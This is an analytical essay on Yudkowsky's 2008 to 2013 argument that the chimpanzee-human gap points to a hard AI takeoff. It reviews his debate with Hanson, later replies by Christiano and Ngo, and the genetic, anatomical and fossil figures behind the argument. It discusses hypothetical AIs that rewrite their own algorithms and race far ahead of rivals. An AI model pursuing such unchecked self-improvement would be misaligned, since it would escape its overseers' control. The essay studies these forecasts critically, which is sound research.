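# Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees to humans for a hard takeoff, 2008 to 2013

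## The 2008 debate and the comparison between chimpanzees and humans

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Their brains still have the same parts in the same layout, though the human brain is three or four times as large. Yet humans have invented algebra and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. Woods and Hare pose this puzzle in the subtitle of *Out of Our Minds*, where they ask how humans came down from the trees and why no one followed.

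Between 2008 and 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued that the contrast between chimpanzees and humans is evidence about AI. He expected that an AI might one day go from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks, and he knew that many people found this absurd. He replied that something like it had already happened. A few million years of ordinary natural selection, working on a primate brain, had produced a species that could do things no amount of chimpanzee effort would achieve. He also argued that selection had got from the early hominids (the human branch after its split from chimpanzees) to modern humans without further improvements becoming steeply harder, and that perhaps the same would be true of an AI improving itself.

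In June 2008 Yudkowsky called this argument "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. In December he wrote that the gap between chimpanzees and humans only "lightly suggests" a threshold.

### The dispute with Hanson

The argument took shape in a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, with whom Yudkowsky shared the blog Overcoming Bias. The two had been arguing for a decade. On a mailing list in September 1998, Hanson asked where Yudkowsky's forecasts of very fast growth came from, if not from analogy with earlier cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) replied, more or less, that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work. By 2008 he had an analogy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts that followed, along with many of their comments on each other's posts.

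Hanson read history as a few modes of growth, each much faster than the one before (the spread of humans, then farming, then industry), and he expected another, in which the world economy would double in between a month and a year. But he objected to the idea that one machine or project could produce such growth alone. In his account, a large community of makers and users improves tools by accumulating thousands of small insights. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he set up a team to exploit this feedback loop. He had not displaced anybody by the time he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

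Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong kind of loop, because a better tool doesn't change its user's brain. In one comment he said he was shocked that Hanson would treat Engelbart's mouse as analogous to a bigger prefrontal cortex.

Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to a barrier to copying. Useful genes do not cross between species, so when protohumans happened on an improvement to the brain, chimpanzees could not copy it. Among humans, inventions spread through imitation and talk, which limits how far the first inventor can get ahead. If Hanson was right, whether a lone AI could pull far ahead depends on whether a similar barrier would stand between it and its rivals. Yudkowsky answered that a human cannot simply take an improved cortical algorithm and use it. That is a fair reply about humans, but Hanson also had other AIs in mind, and he said he was still waiting for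 an argument about them.

Hanson also doubted that the arrival of humans was so special. He wrote that humans, farming and industry were transitions of similar magnitude, judging by the change in growth rates. The two men were partly measuring different things. Hanson counted population and the use of resources, while Yudkowsky wanted to count "optimization power", his term for the ability of a process to find improbably good designs or outcomes.

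Yudkowsky uses a car as his example. If its atoms were rearranged at random, the result would almost certainly not travel. Working cars are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and whatever can produce one has optimization power. Engineers have it, and so does natural selection, which produces wings and eyes without foresight. The definition puts evolution and intelligence on one scale, at least roughly. Yudkowsky needs a common scale because without one, the work it took natural selection to improve brains would be no guide to the work it might take an AI.

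Yudkowsky was predicting a hard takeoff, or "FOOM", which he defined in 2008 as a rise of AI from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) was less definite about the timing, allowing that the climb towards superintelligence might take months or years, or days or seconds.

Yudkowsky thought the main cause of a hard takeoff would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites the algorithms it thinks with, so that each gain helps to produce the next. For example, an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories could then replace its own with the new one. People have invented writing and science and taught one another to think more carefully, but no one has redesigned the human brain. The chimpanzee comparison therefore involves no recursive self-improvement,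 as Yudkowsky said. He considered the advent of human intelligence a break with the past even without it.

### The texts, 2006 to 2013

Yudkowsky made the comparison before the debate, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in August 2006. It appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In the early sections, he argues that humans owe their position on Earth to differences in intelligence between species, whereas people who hear the word "intelligence" think of the difference between Einstein and the village idiot. He remarks that few chief executives or professors are chimpanzees, and that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. A later section already contains the idea of a threshold. Natural selection acted on hominids fairly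 steadily and their brains grew gradually, but their effectiveness in the world rose sharply a few tens of thousands of years ago. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI's effectiveness might also rise sharply, even if its programmers improved it at a steady pace.

*Optimization and the Singularity* followed in June 2008. (Later collections, including Read the Sequences, retitle it *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*.) In it, Yudkowsky addresses the objection that each small improvement to a mind might require exponentially more rewriting than the last. He answers that natural selection worked on the hominid line with roughly constant power and does not seem to have taken exponentially longer for each step.

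The main exchange came that autumn. *Surprised by Brains* (23 November) is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched the universe so far without encountering intelligence, and who disagree about whether brains will prove important. Yudkowsky told commenters that its main purpose was to recover how surprising intelligence would have seemed beforehand. The dialogue serves this modest purpose well by showing that a forecast can sound ridiculous and still come true, but it does not establish how probable Yudkowsky's own forecast is. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December) gives the debate's fullest account of what hominid evolution implies about how hard it is to improve minds, and *Hard Takeoff*, published the next day, suggests that there may also be a threshold.

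Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* developed from a partial transcript of that debate. The transcriber thought some of Yudkowsky's remarks about the brain were wrong. The 2013 report, a MIRI technical paper, is the most careful version of the argument. It separates questions that the blog posts had treated as one and lists objections at length.

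### The numbers

Yudkowsky supported the comparison with a few figures, though his argument depends little on some of them.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky writes that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA. Discover's *The 2% Difference* gives the more familiar figure of 98%. Both are defensible because they count different things. In *More Than Just Apes*, Swamidass (2016) gives more than 98% for the parts of the genome that code for proteins and about 95% overall. The figure falls as one counts more kinds of difference, such as the insertions, deletions, inversions and very large duplications listed in a post on OUPblog. Yoo and colleagues (2025) compared complete ape genomes in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* and found that at least an eighth of an ape's genome does not line up one to one with another species'.

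None of this does the argument much harm, because it never depended much on the percentage. In *Surprised by Brains*, the Skeptic relies on it, reasoning that if hominids turn out to be good at trading ideas, then chimpanzees, with 95% of the same genome, will be 95% as good. The joke is that shared DNA does not convert into shared ability. But the percentage also can't show that the brain changed little. Five percent of a genome of three billion letters is 150 million letters, and nobody can tell from that number how many of them affect the brain, or how much. Biologists have had trouble even with single genes. Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) recalls that FOXP2 was once considered "the language gene", until further research showed that its apparently rapid evolution in humans was an artifact. The short time available is a better reason to think the change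 was limited, though *Hard Takeoff* concedes that it was long enough for a good deal of complex adaptation.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the human brain is three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size; in 2013 he wrote that it is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. These are different comparisons, so they need not agree. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams, according to *Why Evolution Is True*, and a human's about 1,300 to 1,400, which makes the direct ratio nearer three and a half. The "fourfold expansion" in Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* is the growth of the hominid brain over its own history. These differences don't affect Yudkowsky's 2008 point that human intelligence did not take a hundred times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, since all of these ratios are far below a hundred.

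Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what one would expect of a primate brain that size, since primate brains add neurons about in proportion to their mass. She also suggests that the great apes are the exception, with bodies large for their brains, so it may be wrong to call the human brain "three times too large". Her findings fit Yudkowsky's point about hardware, because a brain three times larger should have about three times as many neurons, not a hundred times as many. But they don't show how the neurons are wired, which is where he thought most of the difference lay. Yudkowsky argues that if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. He reads the growth of the brain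 as a sign that improved wiring had made extra brain tissue a net benefit to reproduction, and he warns against treating that growth as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size.

The last figure is the most doubtful. Yudkowsky says that the human prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that has much to do with planning and self-control, is six times as large as in a standard primate our size. Anatomists disagree about where this region ends and what to measure it against. *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large* (Barton and Venditti, 2013) concludes that the lobes are about as big as one would expect given the rest of the brain. *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue and colleagues, 2018) does find an enlargement, with the prefrontal share of the cortex's grey matter up to 1.2 times what it is in chimpanzees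 and 1.9 times what it is in macaques. Multiplying 1.2 by the ratio of brain sizes makes the human prefrontal cortex roughly four times as large as a chimpanzee's. This estimate is rough, and Yudkowsky was comparing humans with a hypothetical primate rather than a real chimpanzee, but six looks high.

This correction bears on the argument. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wonders what the decisive last changes to the hominid brain might have been, and his first candidate is the brain's ability to model or control itself. A greatly outsized prefrontal cortex would have been the obvious place to look for that ability. If the region grew more or less in step with the rest of the brain, this anatomical support is gone. The decisive change could still lie in the brain's wiring, in its overall size, or in knowledge that people pass on to one another and chimpanzees mostly do not. A smaller prefrontal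 cortex does not weaken the claim about how much harder each further gain in ability becomes, and may even support it, since the same gain took less additional tissue.

### Two arguments from one comparison

Yudkowsky makes two arguments, and a single correction can weaken one without affecting the other. They are easy to confuse, partly because he tends to make them close together. In *Surprised by Brains*, the Believer says that evolution does not seem to be hitting diminishing returns, because brains kept growing. Soon afterward he says that a single missing gear might separate walking from flying.

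The threshold argument is that the gap between chimpanzees and humans suggests a point at which a few final changes to a mind produce a leap in ability. The returns argument is that hominid evolution shows no sign of needing ever more selection for each further gain in intelligence. Either argument could be true without the other. Intelligence might have risen smoothly from the common ancestor, with no threshold and with each gain needing the same amount of selection, or it might have leapt once, with each later improvement harder to achieve than the last.

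## Did a few changes to the brain produce a leap in ability?

Yudkowsky never set out the threshold argument in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.
2. Most of the difference lies in what a single human brain can do.
3. Human and chimpanzee brains differ by only a few important changes.
4. So a few changes to a mind can produce a leap in ability.
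5. What held for evolving brains will also hold for AIs that people build.

Nobody in the debate denies that humans can do more. Almost everything else is in dispute, and Yudkowsky himself doubted some of it.

The Skeptic in *Surprised by Brains* doesn't see why there should be a leap. Comparative advantage, a principle of the economist David Ricardo, implies that even a trader who is worse at everything has something worth trading. So hominids ought to trade ideas with chimpanzees, even if the chimpanzees are only 95% as good at producing them. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee offered in return would be worth. Asked why, the Believer can only guess. Learning in childhood may compound, so that a slightly better learner ends up far ahead. Slightly better abstraction may let a mind search for ideas much faster.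 A brain may become powerful enough to control itself. There may be a critical threshold built into thinking itself. Or hominids may have started down a steep genetic slope, with many changes in sequence, that chimpanzees have not reached. Perhaps all of these are true and their effects multiply.

These guesses have different consequences for AI. If hominids just happened to stand at the top of a genetic slope, little follows for programmers, who don't start from an ape's genome. If thinking itself has a threshold, anyone building a mind would run into it. The dialogue leaves open which guess is right. Yudkowsky told readers that he had used knowledge from outside the analogy to choose it, and that he meant it mainly to counter absurdity bias, the habit of rejecting a forecast because it sounds absurd. One reader called it "a brilliant parable on behalf of possibility" but said it had no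 bearing on probability. Any evidence for a threshold has to come from what happened to hominids.

### A last gear or a flight of stairs

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful when it gets its last gear. He thinks there is little evidence for such a gear, because the gap between humans and chimpanzees may instead have come from a cascade of changes. In favor of the idea, he notes that the gross anatomy of human and chimpanzee brains has not diverged much, and that human artifacts suddenly became more sophisticated with the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe.

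Neither point is strong. Similar anatomy does not show similar wiring. People with essentially modern skeletons lived in Africa well over a hundred thousand years before the Cro-Magnons, so the burst of new tools came long after the modern body. A late change in wiring remains possible, since it would leave no trace in a skull, but the long delay fits the slow accumulation of knowledge at least as well.

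Yudkowsky gave inconsistent accounts of how much the brain had changed. In their 2011 debate at Jane Street, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in full, he said that five million years was too short for any major change to the brain's architecture, and he called human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake". In November 2008, a week before *Hard Takeoff*, he had attributed the gap between chimpanzees and humans to "a whole bag of design improvements". He guessed that modeling other minds had led to modeling one's own, which led to recursion, then language, then politics, then selection for outwitting rivals, then sexual selection for wit, "or something". On this account, natural selection continued at the same pace while hominids "fell up the stairs" to greater ability.

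The cascade and the last gear are different explanations. A cascade can produce a large gap in a short time, but it takes many changes, each of which makes the next possible. Yudkowsky remarked that predicting what will cascade seems very difficult. If hominids gained their abilities through a cascade, the comparison with chimpanzees gives little reason to expect that an AI's programmers will one day make a small adjustment and get a leap in ability.

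The last gear can't be literal either. Natural selection keeps a part only if it already helps its owner, so it could not have built a brain that did nothing until the last part was added. The last changes must have improved a mind that already worked. Yudkowsky accepted this, and saw that he therefore had to say what the changes were. He suggested the brain's ability to model or control itself, and then a change in motivation, in which more curious hominids used their existing brainpower in new ways. If that was the cause, he would not expect the leap to recur in AI. He would expect an AI to be more effective at early stages than evolutionary history suggests, presumably because programmers can direct it to useful work from the start. This is close to an objection that Paul Christiano made ten years later.

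### Brains or culture

No human could get to the Moon alone. The people who did it had language, a large population to draw on, and several thousand years of other people's discoveries. If these account for most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, there may have been no great leap in the ability of the individual brain.

Yudkowsky answered the crudest version of this, that a greater number of brains would be enough. He wrote that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, though they have about as much brain in total, and that sixty squirrels do not equal one chimpanzee. He argued that one large mind can do things that several smaller ones cannot, because its parts share far more than words can carry. But the four chimpanzees lack language, inherited knowledge and human brains, so the example doesn't show which of these matters most.

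A better test is to expose an ape to human culture and see what it learns. In 2011 Yudkowsky cited Kanzi, who picked up a good deal as an infant by watching people try to teach his mother. (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee, but Kanzi was a bonobo, a closely related species.) This was impressive, but Kanzi did not learn to do science. Hanson replied that chimpanzees fail in human society largely because they won't take orders, as most animals won't, and that a tamer chimpanzee could do many jobs. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said that plenty of laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence. That is true but doesn't answer the question, because wildness may explain why chimpanzees don't do simple laboratory work but not why none has learned algebra. Kanzi is therefore evidence that the inherited brain matters, though one ape among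 humans is a poor test of what a community of such apes might build up over many generations.

Hanson gave a better account a few days later in his summary, *Debating Yudkowsky*. He writes that humans' main advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture but not enough. Language made human culture more precise and easier to carry, while free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then the benefits become large. Hanson therefore accepts that there was a threshold, but denies that crossing it took any big change in the brain's architecture.

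Research on cultural evolution gives some support to this. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws on work by Lewis and Laland, who found that the usefulness of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the average chain of transmission is 1/(1 − *p*) links long, which is 10 links at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. When a species' copying improves slowly and steadily, its skills last longer and longer, and skills that last can serve as the basis for others. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others (catching a fish is easier than building a house), so the number of skills a species can keep might still rise gradually. Ngo agreed that the argument was not conclusive, but thought accuracy would matter more where one skill depends on another.

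On this account the brain did change, as Kanzi's limits suggest, but it may have needed only to become somewhat better at copying and teaching. The leap was in how much knowledge a population could retain. If so, the threshold argument is weaker as a forecast. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would read much of human knowledge off the internet. Such an AI would start with the benefits of human culture, so it could not surpass humans by repeating the leap that culture gave them over chimpanzees.

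### Thresholds behind and ahead

Yudkowsky took up this problem in 2013, in a passage where he argues with himself through five rounds of reply. He begins by admitting that the more of the gap one attributes to larger populations or to writing, the less remains to be explained by better brains.

The natural reply is that these causes depend on one another. Chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, even if brain-computer interfaces could transfer skills directly between them. Still, speech and writing changed how thought accumulates across people and centuries, and a species can acquire that ability only once. Yudkowsky suggests, however, that humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold of communication. AIs might be able to copy a skill from one mind to another or make a thousand telepathic Einsteins, which people cannot do.

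Yet the first 1% might matter more than the rest. Yudkowsky gives an example in which a thousand individuals who accumulate knowledge at 1% of the ideal outdo a hundred million who accumulate none, but a thousand perfect accumulators still lose to a hundred million at 1%. If output rises in proportion to numbers, the first 1% must multiply each individual's output by more than 100,000, and the remaining 99% by less than 100,000. This objection still allows for a large leap, since an AI that shared knowledge well enough to be ten thousand times as productive as a person would fit the example.

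Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press, and later the industrial revolution, seem to have brought greater gains than speech or writing if humans had already crossed the threshold of communication. The question is fair, but it helps Hanson's case as much as Yudkowsky's. Printing may show that humans still had much to gain from better communication, but they made those gains without any change to their brains.

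Generality may be another threshold that humans have already passed. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky finds this weaker than the argument from communication, because some people probably cannot understand linear algebra at all. Such a person, if immortal and very patient, could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. Being able to run such a simulation is too weak a test of generality, since an immortal mouse would also pass it.

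His final reply is that all gains are one-time gains in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that there is no reason for gains to stop here. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed thresholds. He is less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99% over them "rather than 10% or 0.03%", and he is extremely skeptical that no big thresholds remain. Humans cannot spread onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code, or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error.

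This is a persuasive case that there is room above the human level, but it rests on a list of things that computers might do and brains cannot, and would be about as strong without the comparison to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky concedes that raw records of growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some gain was one-time. That protects him from the objection, but it also means that a past leap cannot show how many remain. Hanson had raised this problem in 2011, when he asked: even if some change of architecture gave humans culture, how many more such changes are there? Yudkowsky thought that one or two would be enough.

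### Could rivals copy the leap?

A leap puts one AI far ahead only if its rivals cannot quickly make the same leap. People copy one another's improvements, which chimpanzees could not do, and after the 2008 debate Hanson was still waiting for a reason why AIs would not copy one another too.

At the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky argued that AI projects resemble species because each tends to write its own code and takes little from the others, much as genes circulate within a species and not between species. Hanson answered that early prototypes are always like this. The inventor of a car need not fit it to existing roads and filling stations, but a car industry has to. He expected an AI industry likewise to adopt common standards and benefit from many users improving the same thing. In his later summary, Hanson added that chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them, while latecomers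 to farming and industry still made big gains.

By 2013 Yudkowsky had accepted the core of this. He writes that hominids would not have pulled far ahead if their genes had been spreading to other primates, however strongly one improvement to the hominid brain encouraged the next. He compares China, whose economy was then growing at about 8% a year, with Australia, whose economy was growing at about 3%. China was growing faster because it could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced.

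Yudkowsky still expected a single AI to pull ahead. AI designs might differ so much that an AI would find it easier to relearn something from data than to import it from a rival, and leading projects might keep their methods secret. But his main reason was speed. If some trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, a rival would be unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. He did not believe in a case that extreme, but he thought large enough returns on self-improvement would have the same effect. This argument assumes the rapid growth that the comparison with chimpanzees was supposed to make plausible. He had also moved some way towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms, and this, along with Hanson's arguments, had persuaded him that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

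Hanson accepted that a sharp threshold could exist. He thought the most likely route to human-level machines was to scan a brain and simulate it. He said a simulation would be useless if it were only almost right, but as capable as a person once it worked. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees were a similar case, since dialing 90% of his phone number correctly does not get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson was "more skeptical" of that comparison, and again attributed the difference between chimpanzees and humans to social life.

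### What evolution was selecting for

Even if a few changes to the brain did produce a leap in ability, the leap might be a peculiarity of evolution. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Chimpanzees have little use for these abilities, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused for millions of years. Once such changes began to help hominids reproduce, progress was fast. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful at every stage, so they would adopt such changes as they found them.

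*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a company that designs excellent products but forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because management had neglected something obvious. Christiano's alternative would still be fast by ordinary standards. He expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled within one, but gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

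Ngo doubted that developers would be so thorough, since researchers can spend years looking in the wrong direction while unused potential builds up. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* he put only 30% confidence in the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. He was also unsure that evolution had missed anything easy, and put 50% on the claim that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture. A commenter who gives his name as Rohin replied that it doesn't matter how clever the selector is. A physicist who has never studied abstract algebra may learn it very quickly once he starts, simply because he wasn't trying to before.

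In discussions in 2021, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant requires mastering many fields that our ancestors never encountered, and evolution was never going to train an animal for each one separately. Yet brains selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could do it. He granted that progress should look "at least somewhat different" when people aim at generality directly. But he argued that if a modest number of genes, added to a chimpanzee-like animal, opened up so many fields at once, there is some way to do that, and AI developers may also find it suddenly.

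This reply is good up to a point. Wanting a useful machine does not guarantee a series of steadily more useful ones, because developers can choose a halfway version only if one works. But halfway versions of humans did exist. According to the same blog post, *Homo erectus* probably had language, though not mathematics, and spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. The gap between chimpanzees and humans looks so large today partly because the species in between are extinct.

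A rise in ability might be quick even if it has intermediate steps. The post compares the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when most major groups of animals first appear, with the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans correspond to about one year of AI history. The post calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced", and there is no reason to think the two histories are proportional. Christiano persuaded its author not to give the chimpanzee example too much weight, and the author complained that Yudkowsky kept bringing up chimpanzees after urging everyone to stop arguing from analogies.

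## Did intelligence become harder for evolution to improve?

The returns argument requires only that successive gains in ability did not take ever more selection, not that ability leapt. Yudkowsky tests this by looking at how long selection took. Suppose each gain had required ten times as much selection as the one before, and selection had worked at a steady rate. Then the stage from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have lasted about ten times as long as the stage from *Australopithecus*, a genus of small-brained hominids that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*. He allows 3.2 million years for the earlier stage, so the later one should have taken 32 million years, but it took 1.8 million.

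Natural selection is a poor designer. It relies on random mutation, can't plan ahead, and acquired no better methods while hominids were evolving (nothing comparable to the much earlier invention of sex). Yet Yudkowsky wrote in *Hard Takeoff* that the improvement in intelligence looked roughly linear or accelerating. He infers that if such a crude process kept making progress, improving a mind presumably does not get steeply harder, at least up to the human level.

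But the selection pressure on intelligence can change even if evolution's method does not. A cattle breeder who becomes ten times as choosy gets faster results by the same method. The time evolution took to improve intelligence shows how difficult the improvement was only if that pressure stayed about the same, and by 2013 Yudkowsky thought it almost certainly had not.

### Markers on the fossil record

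In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky first raises a simpler objection. Anatomists gave the names *Australopithecus*, *erectus* and *sapiens* to fossils, and did not choose these names to mark equal steps in intelligence. If the earlier stage brought ten times as much improvement as the later one, the rate of improvement fell to less than a fifth of its earlier value. Yudkowsky admits that his reply is not rigorous. Judging from throat shapes, tools, campfires and a chart of brain sizes, he thinks progress looks linear or a little better than linear, and certainly not worse.

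His dates are a little off. The two intervals add up to five million years, but the oldest known *Australopithecus* fossils are about 4.2 million years old. The oldest *Homo erectus* fossils are about 2 million years old, and the oldest that most specialists assign to *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old. The stages between first appearances therefore lasted about 2.2 million and 1.7 million years, so the later stage is still shorter.

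Typical brain sizes are about 450 cubic centimeters for *Australopithecus*, 850 for early *Homo erectus* and 1,350 for *Homo sapiens*. The brain gained about 400 cubic centimeters in the earlier stage and 500 in the later, which looks like acceleration. In proportion to its size, however, it grew by about 90% and then by about 60%, which is nearly the same percentage rate per million years. These figures are uncertain, since early *erectus* skulls range from about 550 to 900, but neither the absolute nor the proportional growth shows a steep slowdown. This comparison also leaves out hominids such as *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, so selection did not push every branch towards larger brains.

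The tools fit Yudkowsky's description less well. Handaxes appear about 1.75 million years ago and change only slowly for more than a million years, while most of the impressive artifacts come from the last hundred thousand years. This pattern is neither linear nor what diminishing returns would look like, and the late improvement may be due more to culture than to brains.

Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had diminished steeply, humans should have close competitors. If full syntax was far harder to evolve than a simple protolanguage, chimpanzees should have had time to reach protolanguage while hominids were still evolving syntax. He notes that millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest. But chimpanzees would catch up only if selection were pushing them in the same direction, and humans did have close competitors until recently.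 Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and died out about 40,000 years ago. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from following. If so, the lack of rivals today is weak evidence about how hard that level is to reach.

### Why bigger brains are evidence

The growth of the brain gives Yudkowsky a better argument, because the brain could have shrunk instead. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Natural selection should divide energy among the organs so that the last unit the brain uses adds about as much to reproduction as the last unit used by, say, the immune system. Otherwise, individuals who shifted energy from one to the other would leave more offspring.

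Now suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it does the same work on only 19% of the body's energy. If hunters can already outwit any deer, and more thought would bring them nothing else, the spare energy is more useful elsewhere and the brain shrinks. It also shrinks if more tissue yields hardly any more thought, perhaps because one part of the brain scales badly. Yudkowsky illustrates bad scaling with meals of one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of labor, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on, so nine meals take 45 + 9 = 54 units. Even if the buns needed no labor, 54 units would not be enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs take 55.

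Because hominid brains grew, Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made extra brain tissue worth growing, since the tissue now added enough thought to increase the number of offspring. Economists call this kind of effect, where greater efficiency leads to greater spending, the Jevons paradox. For example, when lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting because each unit of electricity produces more light.

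This is good evidence against steeply diminishing returns if the change came from better wiring. But meat and cooking may have given hominids more energy, and life in larger groups may have made thinking more useful. Either could have enlarged the brain without improving its wiring.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument leaves the size of the returns unknown. It also does not separate how much extra brain tissue improves thought from how much better thought increases reproduction. Yudkowsky notes, for example, that von Neumann had only one child. Brains may have stopped growing larger because large heads make childbirth dangerous, though he doubts that humans are right at this limit. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so he concludes that selection for brain size itself has not been strong very recently.

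In a footnote, Yudkowsky goes further and allows that better wiring may recently have reduced the brain's energy use instead of making it bigger. In that case, either extra brain tissue or extra thought brings less benefit than it once did. This concession is awkward for his argument because the most recent part of the curve is closest to human-level AI.

### If selection on intelligence intensified

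The more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on having good ones. Wits are more likely to decide a contest between humans than one between scorpions, where armor may matter more. Yudkowsky considers an extreme case in which selection on brains became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* appeared. The 1.8 million years since then would have included as much selection on brains as 1.8 billion years at the old rate, which is longer than animals have existed. The step from *erectus* to *sapiens* might then have been enormously hard, and looked easy only because so much selection went into it.

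Yudkowsky accepts that selection intensified, perhaps by a lot. In 2008 he thought any acceleration was probably due to a cascade of adaptations. By 2013 he thought stronger selection could explain it just as well, so he had no firm reason to conclude from the record that improvements had become easier. He still denied that they had become much harder.

The human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, without the new organs that such strong selection might be expected to build. Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that some genes must spread before others can. If gene B helps only those who already carry gene A, selection cannot favor B until A is common, and gene C may have to wait for both. Stronger selection shortens each wait and lets more independent changes spread at the same time, but only a limited number of changes can occur in sequence over a few hundred thousand generations.

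His main reply uses two formulas from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its bearers an advantage *s*, so that they leave on average 1 + *s* offspring for every one that others leave. The chance that it spreads through the whole population is about 2*s*. Even useful mutations usually vanish by chance while only a few individuals carry them. If the mutation does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

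Yudkowsky's example is a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000. Its chance of spreading through the whole population is 2 × 0.03, or 6%. Since ln(500,000) is about 13.12, spreading takes 2 × 13.12/0.03, or 875 generations, which is about 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. With an advantage of only 0.1%, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 26,000 generations, or about 650,000 years. Population size matters much less, since the 3% mutation would still need about 600 generations in a population of 10,000.

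If brains had become so hard to improve that each new mutation gave its bearers an advantage of 0.1% instead of 3%, evolution would have almost stopped. Five million years is about 200,000 generations, enough time for more than two hundred 3% mutations to spread one after another but fewer than eight at 0.1%, and most of the weaker ones would never spread at all. Since evolution did not slow down that much, Yudkowsky concludes that individual mutations must have kept giving large advantages. He was shocked to hear the claim that genetic change had sped up a hundredfold since the start of farming, but he thinks his conclusion would hold even if that were true.

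The minimum advantage is probably lower than this suggests. The formulas describe one new mutation at a time, but a trait that depends on thousands of genes, as intelligence seems to, can change quickly even if each gene contributes only a tiny part of the advantage. Animal breeders rely on this. Yudkowsky's reasoning works better for changes that depend on one another, because those have to spread one after another.

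### Offspring and intelligence

Yudkowsky concedes a more serious gap, which is that the formulas set a minimum for how much a successful mutation adds to reproduction but not for how much it adds to intelligence. Under sexual selection, if everyone wants the smartest mate available, being slightly smarter than a rival may bring many more children. Mutations could then keep spreading as fast as ever while each added less and less to intelligence. Being slightly better does not bring a similarly large benefit to a machine trying to work out how proteins fold.

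In 2008 one reader argued that brains had been helping to design brains for millions of years through sexual selection, because brains choose mates, so an AI doing the same would be nothing new. Yudkowsky replied that no cavewoman ever chose a man because his slightly mutated visual cortex would make further useful mutations possible later on. Mate choice puts more pressure on a trait but adds no foresight. He is right about that, but the lack of foresight is also why his later concession matters. Sexual selection can keep exaggerating a trait after it has stopped being much use for anything else, as it did with the peacock's tail.

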